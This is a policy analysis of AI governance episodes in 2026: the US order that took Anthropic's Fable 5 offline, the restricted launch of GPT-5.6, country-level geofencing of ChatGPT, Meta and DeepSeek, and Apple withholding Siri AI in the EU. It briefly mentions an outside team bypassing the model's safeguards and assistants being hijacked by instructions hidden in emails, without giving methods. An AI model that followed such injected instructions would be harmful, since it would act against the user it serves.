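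The two sides also disagree about what happened in the talks. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic brushed off the government's first concerns. A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had received no details and never refused to fix anything (both accounts are in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both could be partly true, since Anthropic could have refused to withdraw a model while offering to repair it. Neither side disputes that Anthropic left Fable 5 running until the law required it to stop.

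The government had a better case for caution than Anthropic acknowledges in its statement. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Only safeguards kept the public from using that ability through Fable 5, and an outside team bypassed some of them within days of the launch. Anthropic also accepts that somebody will probably eventually find a bypass that works across a wide range of attacks. An official who could not yet tell how much the first bypass made possible had some reason to want the model offline while specialists checked.

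But that argument supports a short pause, and it depends on what the specialists then found. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, handles the assessment work (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly caused the emergency. However, this is Anthropic's account of their opinion, published in the post announcing a settlement with the government.

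Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay that month, provided that outside assessment found unacceptable risks and that there was protection against political favouritism. The June order came with no published assessment and no such protection.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

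The main legal question is whether answering a user's prompt exports anything. The user receives text, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on servers belonging to the company or its cloud provider. BIS told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

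Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's best available reply, which rests on distillation. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might gradually give away the technology. The essay does not accept this argument, because determined engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

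Rozenshtein, who called the legal framework "facially plausible", suggested another route. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. But the Harvard essay notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

The military intelligence regulation concerns a list of countries, but the letter applied worldwide, including to Canadians and Australians. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has some factual basis but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

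Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested competing models against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for an is-informed letter.

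Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. The legal challenge came from one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike the order down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the case could get far, so the legality of such orders remains largely open. Even a legally doubtful order can take a model offline, because a company that defies it risks prosecution if the order is valid, while one that obeys loses some weeks of sales if it is not.

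### Whether the order was political

The order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and barred Pentagon contractors from dealing with it. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness but called it "cartoonish" either way. Others told Anthropic that it had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

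In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record offered to justify those earlier measures "slim." The ruling makes it easier to imagine that the June order was also retaliation, but does not establish it, because a different department issued that order under a different law, after a warning from one of Anthropic's investors.

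Jassy had warned about every leading lab, but only Anthropic received a letter. This is the hardest fact to explain on security grounds alone. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later partly explains it.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. On 26 June the company launched the model only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that the restriction came at the government's request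 and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

OpenAI delayed a launch rather than withdrawing a model. It gave up roughly two weeks of general sales on request, without receiving a letter that threatened penalties. But it had seen Anthropic receive such a letter two weeks earlier, so it was still under pressure to comply.

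Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the OpenAI case as settling whether the government had singled Anthropic out. The case shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. It does not fully clear them of favouritism, because OpenAI got a polite request before its launch and Anthropic got an order after its launch. The difference may be due to the companies' conduct, since OpenAI agreed to hold back and Anthropic did not. Bad feeling from the Pentagon dispute may also have contributed, and the public evidence does not show how much each factor mattered.

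The episode changed the meaning of the voluntary scheme in Trump's executive order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise, and the progressive Center for American Progress makes much the same case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases, but two other people said it was now choosing who got early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

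The government reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company deciding whether to launch a new model therefore has little guidance beyond these two cases.

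### The terms on which access returned

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained the model this way, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The public had to wait for Fable 5, which has more safeguards. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from the next day.

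Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the licence requirement. Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports from the letter that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

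The main change to the product was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, which affects ordinary programmers. By Anthropic's own account, the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, so the company made its product somewhat worse to close a gap it did not consider dangerous.

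Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It opened a channel for outside researchers to report new bypasses. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale might have settled the June argument in days, since the two sides mostly disagreed about severity.

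Much of this resembles what the executive order had asked companies to do voluntarily. Anthropic had worked with government testers before, so not all of this was a concession, but the company had strong reasons to settle. It had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and Bove notes that investors would worry that the government could turn off its models at will.

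### What made the shutdown quick and bearable

On 12 June, the argument before the shutdown took longer than the shutdown itself. A company can switch off a hosted frontier model worldwide in an evening, which removes one practical objection to rules with short deadlines.

The shutdown also caused far less disruption than it might have. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers can have depended on it yet. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and businesses could send their requests to those instead. They were not full replacements, because Fable 5 was more capable than anything Anthropic had previously released to the public, but most people could carry on with their work. The interruption lasted less than three weeks. An order to switch off every Claude model, or a single model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year, would meet much more resistance from the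 company and its customers.

Anthropic's compliance that evening is weak evidence of willingness, because disobeying risked criminal penalties. Its refusal earlier that day is stronger evidence, since senior officials had asked a company known for its concern with safety to take down a model for safety reasons, and it kept the model running. Anthropic thought the evidence of danger was weak, and its later tests give that view some support, so this is not a clear case of a firm putting sales before safety. It does show that a voluntary request can fail when the company and the government disagree about the danger, even if the company later chooses to accept delays, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

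## Switching a feature off in one country only

The US order on Fable 5 depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check. Most national rules depend on the user's location, which a firm can usually work out. OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have each responded to a national data protection authority by removing something in that country and leaving it on elsewhere. OpenAI blocked a whole service and then changed it. Meta switched off more than the authority had demanded, and DeepSeek took down its app but left its website running.

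### How a geofence places a user

To geofence a feature, a firm needs evidence of where each user is, and there are five common sources. Every request to a hosted model carries an IP address, which commercial databases match to a country. The user's account often records a country chosen at sign-up. Apple and Google assign each app store account to a national store, and a developer can remove an app from one of those stores. Paying customers have a billing address. A phone can also report its location if its owner allows it.

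None of these signals proves that someone is in the country. Under a rule that protects people who are in Italy, each one makes different mistakes:

| Signal | People it wrongly blocks | People it wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Travellers abroad whose phone or company network still sends traffic through Italy | Visitors whose phones send traffic through their home country; staff on a foreign company's network |
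| Account country | Italians who moved away and never updated their account | Foreigners in Italy with an account from home; anyone who gave a false country |
| App store region | Italians abroad who still use the Italian store | People in Italy with a foreign store account; anyone who already has the app or uses the website |
| Billing address | People abroad who pay with an Italian card | Users of a free version; staff whose foreign employer pays |
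| Device location | Very few people, mostly near a border | Anyone who refuses to share a location, unless the firm blocks them too |

The signals can also conflict. A German tourist in Rome has a German account, a German card and a German app store, and her phone's traffic probably joins the internet in Germany. Only her phone's location shows that she is in Italy. A firm that blocks anyone with a single Italian signal will cut off many Italians living abroad. If it blocks only people whose five signals are all Italian, it will let in most visitors and everyone who uses the free version.

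Some users deliberately get round a geofence, and how much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to protect ordinary people's privacy, a block that stops nine users in ten achieves most of that purpose. It achieves much less if the rule is meant to keep a dangerous capability from a few determined people, because they are the most likely to get round the block.

### Italy and ChatGPT in spring 2023

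On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of users in Italy. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the order took effect immediately. The Garante objected that OpenAI told people too little about what it collected and lacked a sufficient legal basis for gathering personal data to train its models. It also accused the company of exposing children to "absolutely unsuitable answers", according to The Local.

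The order restricted the use of data, not the chatbot itself. But ChatGPT has to process what users type to answer them, so in practice OpenAI could no longer serve people in Italy. Al Jazeera's *ChatGPT available to users in Italy a month after temporary ban* describes OpenAI itself taking the service offline there. This was a withdrawal because existing users lost access as well as new ones.

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April, its managers met the commissioners by video two days later, and the company then asked them to lift the ban. The Garante replied with nine conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend the ban once the company had done so.

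Those seven required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and to show it to people connecting from Italy before they registered. OpenAI also had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected or erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. Users connecting from Italy also had to pass an age gate based on the age they entered.

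ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying the company had "met or clarified" the issues, which leaves some doubt about whether it had fully met every condition.

The other two conditions were due after the service could return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million for several violations, including failing to carry out the campaign. If the Garante was right, OpenAI met the conditions for restoring the service in Italy but did not meet one that was due afterwards.

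No court has settled whether the Garante was right. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), a judge annulled its fine against OpenAI because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company with its main European office in one member state answers chiefly to that state's authority. OpenAI had no such office in spring 2023, so each national authority could act on its own territory. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

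The ruling implies that, under the GDPR, a national authority like the Garante is freest to act alone against a firm with no office in the EU, but it also has the least power over such a firm.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

The sudden block let economists compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, France and Austria. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much the Italians' output changed after the block and subtracted the change in the other two countries. This assumes that output would otherwise have changed by the same amount in all three countries.

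In the first two business days, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as expected to publish a new release of their software. The gap then disappeared. This finding is less solid than it sounds because releases are rare. About 2.4% of these users made one on a given day, so halving the rate meant a drop of 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no statistically significant fall, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect.

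Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall fall in output. Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed changes. But Italian users as a whole did less routine work, becoming about a third less likely to close an "issue", a logged bug or task.

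One possible explanation is that in early 2023 ChatGPT often gave beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix. Kreitmeir and Raschky also say it may have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same block, found that Italian users were 8.7% less productive in the first week. It is therefore unclear whether the block helped or hurt programmers overall. Neither study measured the effect of losing all AI help, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot kept working in Italy. A programmer who lost a 2026 model would also lose a far more capable tool than the one blocked in Italy.

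The evidence that people tried to get round the block is more consistent. The 2023 paper used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the block. Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the week, on Google's relative scale. Use of the anonymity network Tor rose by roughly 9% on one measure and barely changed on another.

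These figures cover internet users in general and do not show how many people reached ChatGPT. People who searched for a tool may not have used it, and Google's scale does not give the number of searches. Many employers forbid such tools on their networks, as the 2024 paper notes, so the block was probably more effective at work than at home.

### Brazil and Meta in July 2024

The Brazilian order was narrower than the Italian one. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, told Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI and suspended the part of its new privacy policy that allowed this, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz's summary, *ANPD determina suspensão cautelar do tratamento de dados pessoais para treinamento* (2024). *Meta training AI models on citizen data gets a hard não* (2024) reported that Meta had five business days to comply or face a fine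 of 50,000 reais a day, about $8,900. The daily fine was equal to about six seconds of Meta's profit in early 2024.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority upheld the order but gave the company more time to prove it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The Hacker News' *Meta Halts AI Use in Brazil Following Data Protection Authority's Ban* (2024) reported that Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil about a week later, while it negotiated.

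Meta's withdrawal of its AI tools in Brazil looks like over-compliance. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, had objected to training on Brazilians' data, and Meta could in principle have stopped that while still letting Brazilians use tools built on models it had already trained. Meta may have been cautious because what people type into a chatbot can become training data, and separating the two quickly may have been hard. It may also have expected Brazilians who missed the tools to blame the regulator. Meta's reasons for delaying its EU launch are similarly unclear.

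Meta itself decided to remove the tools, and the daily fine was too small to explain the decision. The case shows that a large firm will give up a feature in a big market during a dispute, but it is weak evidence that a regulator can force a firm to do so.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. It offers a free chatbot through an app and a website, and also publishes open-weight models, which geofencing cannot block.

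The Garante asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone but that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

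The order seems to have had little effect. Longo found in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italians who had already downloaded the app could keep using it and that the website remained open. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, but it had no legal power to make them block the site. Italian law allows such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy law.

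Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), was meanwhile investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. Its decision records a test on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, in which DeepSeek answered a greeting in Italian. Removing the app from the app stores had stopped new downloads, but DeepSeek kept the service available on its website. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the service as "effectively excluded from the Italian market", which is true of the app stores but not of the website.

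DeepSeek could have closed the website to Italians. It promised AGCM, the competition authority, that it would show its terms of use in Italian to anyone with an Italian network address, and a server that can do this can also refuse the connection. DeepSeek probably accommodated AGCM and not the Garante because their demands differed so much. AGCM wanted clearer warnings, which cost little, and could fine the company up to €10 million if it broke its promises, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The Garante wanted it to stop serving Italians altogether.

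South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended a temporary suspension, and DeepSeek removed its app from the Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025. People who had already installed the app or used the website could continue using them, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed*. The commission could only advise these users not to enter personal information.

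DeepSeek changed its service during the suspension. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that on 17 March the company began letting users opt out of having their data used for training. DeepSeek also introduced age checks. On 24 April the commission announced that the company had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. It told DeepSeek to delete the transferred prompts and appoint a representative in South Korea, and gave the company ten days to accept, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

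Downloads resumed on 28 April, with a privacy policy in Korean. *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* (Asia Business Daily) reports that DeepSeek only partly accepted the recommendations, while *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reports a formal notice of acceptance.

The South Korean regulator gave the company a specific list of changes and a date, as the Garante had done in 2023. The Garante's 2025 order listed DeepSeek's violations but set no conditions for a return. That may have given the company less reason to negotiate, though it had already denied that European law applied to it.

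### Fencing off a country or changing the product everywhere

A firm that blocks its product in one country can leave it unchanged elsewhere but loses users in that country. Changing the product everywhere avoids having to run separate versions but subjects all users to one country's rule. A firm can also do one after the other. OpenAI complied with the Garante's order by blocking access in Italy for four weeks while it made the changes the regulator wanted.

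The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when firms choose to change their products everywhere. She gives five conditions for it. The market must be too large to abandon, and its regulators must have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules. The rules must be strict, since a firm that follows the strictest rule will usually satisfy the others. They must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, making a separate version for that market must be illegal elsewhere, technically difficult or too expensive.

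Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which firms change products sold outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They considered both likely for parts of the EU's AI regulation. Their prediction concerned the proposed AI Act and new liability rules, so cases under data protection law test it only indirectly.

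Of Bradford's conditions, the last fits hosted AI least well. A carmaker that builds a different engine for one country needs new parts and perhaps a new production line, but an AI firm can add a location check to its server. The cheaper it is to treat one country differently, the less reason a firm has to change the product for everyone.

ChatGPT's return to Italy shows both outcomes. OpenAI applied many of its changes across Europe, including a form for opting out of data processing and a fuller privacy policy, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. But it announced the age check for Italy alone. A privacy notice is easy to extend to other countries, while an age check adds a step for every user and turns some away. Even the wider changes are weak evidence for a *de facto* effect, because the GDPR already applied in the rest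 of the EU.

EU law already had a *de jure* effect in Brazil, whose data protection law borrows heavily from the GDPR. But when the ANPD used that law, Meta suspended its tools only in Brazil, so the spread of the rule did not lead to a wider product change.

DeepSeek fits Bradford's theory mainly because so many of her conditions for a Brussels effect were missing. It had no office outside China, charged Italian users nothing and did not advertise in Italy, so it would have lost little by leaving the country. The Garante also lacked the power to enforce its order. DeepSeek promised the competition authority Italian terms and warnings, which the authority described as the company's first national customisation anywhere in the world, whereas a Brussels effect would have led it to make the same changes everywhere.

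DeepSeek's promise to reduce the number of false answers its models give, through better training data and further training, could still benefit users outside Italy. Since models are expensive to train, the company has little reason to build a more accurate one just for Italy. But it would want more accurate models even without the promise, and Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told The Star that such technical improvements were harder to guarantee than changes to the interface.

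The three cases therefore give only limited support to the prediction of a *de facto* effect. Firms can extend changes to notices and forms to other countries because they are cheap, and changes to a model because keeping separate versions is expensive. A restriction that a server can apply user by user, such as an age check or a blocked feature, is much more likely to stay in the country that required it.

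### When the output still crosses the border

Blocking a feature in one country may not count as withdrawing it there, because people abroad can still use it to harm residents. Suppose Italy bans a tool that makes realistic fake pictures of real people, and the firm blocks it for everyone in the country. Someone in Switzerland could still use it to make a fake picture of a woman in Milan and post it where her colleagues will see it.

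People in Italy have lost access to the tool because of the geofence. This gives little protection to a woman in Milan who was never going to use the tool, because she needs protection from what other people do with it.

The ChatGPT block had the same limitation. One of the Garante's complaints was that OpenAI did not deal properly with false information in the chatbot's answers, which can harm people who have never used it. During the block, someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Rome and get an invented biography. The block also did not affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used for training.

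The conditions of 11 April protected people who did not use ChatGPT better than the block did, because they gave them a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or erased. OpenAI could limit the correction tool to people connecting from Italy, but a correction helps a person in Rome much more if it also changes what ChatGPT tells people in Paris.

A geofence can therefore satisfy a rule that protects users from the product, such as the Illinois therapy law, because a conversation in another state doesn't affect people in Illinois. If the rule protects other people, the geofence prevents only the harm caused by users inside the country. Country blocks on Grok's image editing have this weakness. A law could instead forbid the firm to make fake pictures of anyone in Italy, wherever the user is. The firm would then have to know where the person in the picture lives, which it can't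 determine from any of the five signals.

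## Holding a product back from the European Union

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer its rebuilt voice assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, at least for now. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek each withdrew something that people in one country were already using, whereas Apple held its product back before EU users had it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access to their systems. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, replied that nothing in it prevented Apple from offering the assistant.

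### How a withheld launch differs from a withdrawal

iPhone owners in the EU kept the older Siri, so all Apple gave up was revenue it might have earned. Outsiders can only guess at the amount, and at when Apple would have launched without the law. A late product looks the same from outside whether a regulator or unfinished software held it up, so a firm can blame a law for a delay it would have had anyway.

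Holding a product back can also give the firm leverage over regulators. A customer waiting for a new feature still has a working phone, and may well blame whoever the firm names as the obstacle. The firm can then offer to launch the feature in return for a softer rule. A firm that has withdrawn a product can also press for a softer rule, as Ash did when it asked Illinois users to write to their legislators, but it loses customers while it waits. When ByteDance shut down its companions, some users uninstalled the app in protest.

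The DMA sets no calendar date for sharing access to a feature like Siri AI. The duty begins when Apple makes the feature available in the EU, so Apple can legally postpone its deadline for as long as it likes by withholding the feature there.

### What the Digital Markets Act asks of Apple

The European Commission designates certain companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services. Apple is a gatekeeper for the App Store, the Safari browser and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Article 6(7) of the Act requires Apple to provide interoperability, which means letting other companies use, free of charge, the same features of those operating systems that its own services use. Apple may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" steps to protect the system's integrity if it can justify them.

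For a rival smartwatch, interoperability means things such as letting the owner reply to a notification, but an assistant needs far more. For example, if Siri AI can search a user's messages for the restaurant a friend mentioned and then book a table in another app, Apple has to let another company's assistant do the same for a user who prefers it and consents.

Apple objected to what it called regulators' "extreme interpretation" of this duty in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, published on 8 June 2026. It argued that this interpretation would give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the power to read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing control. It added that security researchers have already shown how to hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. The risk is real, since an assistant that reads an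 email can mistake instructions hidden in it for its owner's. Siri AI presumably faces the same attacks, so Apple's case depends on its own assistant being better protected than a rival's would be.

Apple responded with the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between rival assistants and the phone. MacTechNews' *Bloomberg: Siri AI in der EU kann noch lange dauern* (2026) explains that a rival would send a request to Apple's agent, which would pass back only what the request needed, rather than have standing access to the user's mail, messages and photos. This would limit the damage a hijacked assistant could do. It would also let Apple control, through its software, how much each competitor sees.

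Apple had designed the agent but not yet built it, and proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU first and phase in the agent over 18 months. Until the agent was complete, Siri AI would have been able to do things on an iPhone that no rival could.

### The Commission's reply

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described the same plan as a request for an 18-month exemption. He said the Commission would not grant one, just as a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, because Apple offered to comply in stages and, on the Commission's reading, would have been in breach until the last stage.

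In its Q&A, the Commission adds that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in the young market for AI assistants. According to MacTechNews, some critics suspect that Apple wanted the time to sign up as many customers as possible for its paid iCloud service.

Apple and the European Commission disagree about how hard Apple tried. Apple says it offered solutions over several months and the Commission accepted none of them. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Regnier as describing "a few contacts", and the Commission says Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply. According to MacTechNews, the Commission complained that Apple could not show it any interfaces or documentation, which a rival's engineers would need to connect their assistant. Both positions could be reasonable, because Apple had a design to propose but, by the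 Commission's account, nothing that anyone could use yet.

The Commission's statements are not fully consistent. The Q&A calls the absence a "conscious decision" by Apple, but Regnier said that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU privacy and security standards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026), a Reuters report. If Apple was unable to do so, the Act ruled out the only version of Siri AI that Apple had ready for EU iPhones, even though it does not ban Siri AI itself.

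### The dispute from June to November 2026

Tim Cook, Apple's outgoing chief executive, spoke by video on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital rules. The Commission called the talks "constructive", but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that neither side gave details of any agreement. Apple released its new software on 14 September without Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. That month the Commission said it was asking Apple to let users choose other assistants, not to lower its security standards.

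On 13 October Apple introduced HomeView, a tablet with a speaker for the home, and said in the small print that it would not sell the device in the EU. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, attributes this to the absence of Siri AI there. Apple was by then giving up sales of a physical product as well as any revenue from Siri AI. Schwuchow also notes that Apple had added a sentence to the small print saying it was working constructively with the EU on a way forward. In June Apple had accused the regulators of refusing to engage constructively.

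Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones on 2 November, according to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026). The article reports that the journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event that the prospects were better than the small print implied. mobiFlip links the improvement to an agreement over alternative app stores and guesses that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones in spring 2027. Apple had given no date. Its announcements up to 13 November, when HomeView went on sale elsewhere, include no EU launch.

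### Comparing the iPhone with the Mac

Siri AI did launch in the EU on the Mac, in English. The Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system, so the duty in Article 6(7) does not apply to it.

| Device | Does Article 6(7) cover its operating system? | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Yes | No |
| iPad | Yes | No |
| Mac | No | Yes, in English |
| Vision Pro headset | No | Yes, according to Apple's June statement |
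| Apple Watch | No | No, because it needs an iPhone with Siri AI |

This is close to a natural experiment, because the company, the assistant, the customers and the EU laws that apply to every device, such as the GDPR, are the same on both sides. The Mac can serve as the comparison group, as French programmers did when economists studied the effect of the ChatGPT block on Italian programmers.

The comparison counts against mobiFlip's preferred explanation that Apple had not finished Siri AI and used the EU as an excuse. The assistant was still a test version in the autumn and lacked German, among other languages. Apple had also struggled to finish it for Americans. In May it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the late launch, according to MacRumors (2026). But Apple gave the test version to Mac owners in Dublin and could have given it to iPhone owners there too. An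 overstretched engineering team may explain why the interface for rivals was not ready, but it cannot explain why Apple withheld the assistant from iPhones and not from Macs.

Apple said that Siri AI would not be available at all in China, where the DMA does not apply, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. An obstacle to the assistant itself would keep it off every device, as in China. In the EU, by contrast, availability differs between devices, as one would expect from a rule about particular operating systems.

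So the DMA almost certainly explains why Apple treated the devices differently. The comparison can't show whether Apple held Siri AI back because the law left it no choice or because it was fighting the law, since either motive would lead to the same split between devices. Apple had no legal excuse for withholding Siri AI from the Mac, and its absence from the phone puts the most pressure on Brussels.

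The Mac launch also weakens Apple's security argument somewhat. Mac owners have long been able to install software from outside Apple's store and give it wide access to their files, and Apple still released Siri AI on Macs. Apple could reply that a phone holds more of a person's private information.

### The argument that Apple is bargaining

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, thinks the company is using the delay as leverage and may hope that frustrated European customers will push the Commission to soften its position. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports the argument and stresses that it is Gurman's opinion, which Apple has not confirmed.

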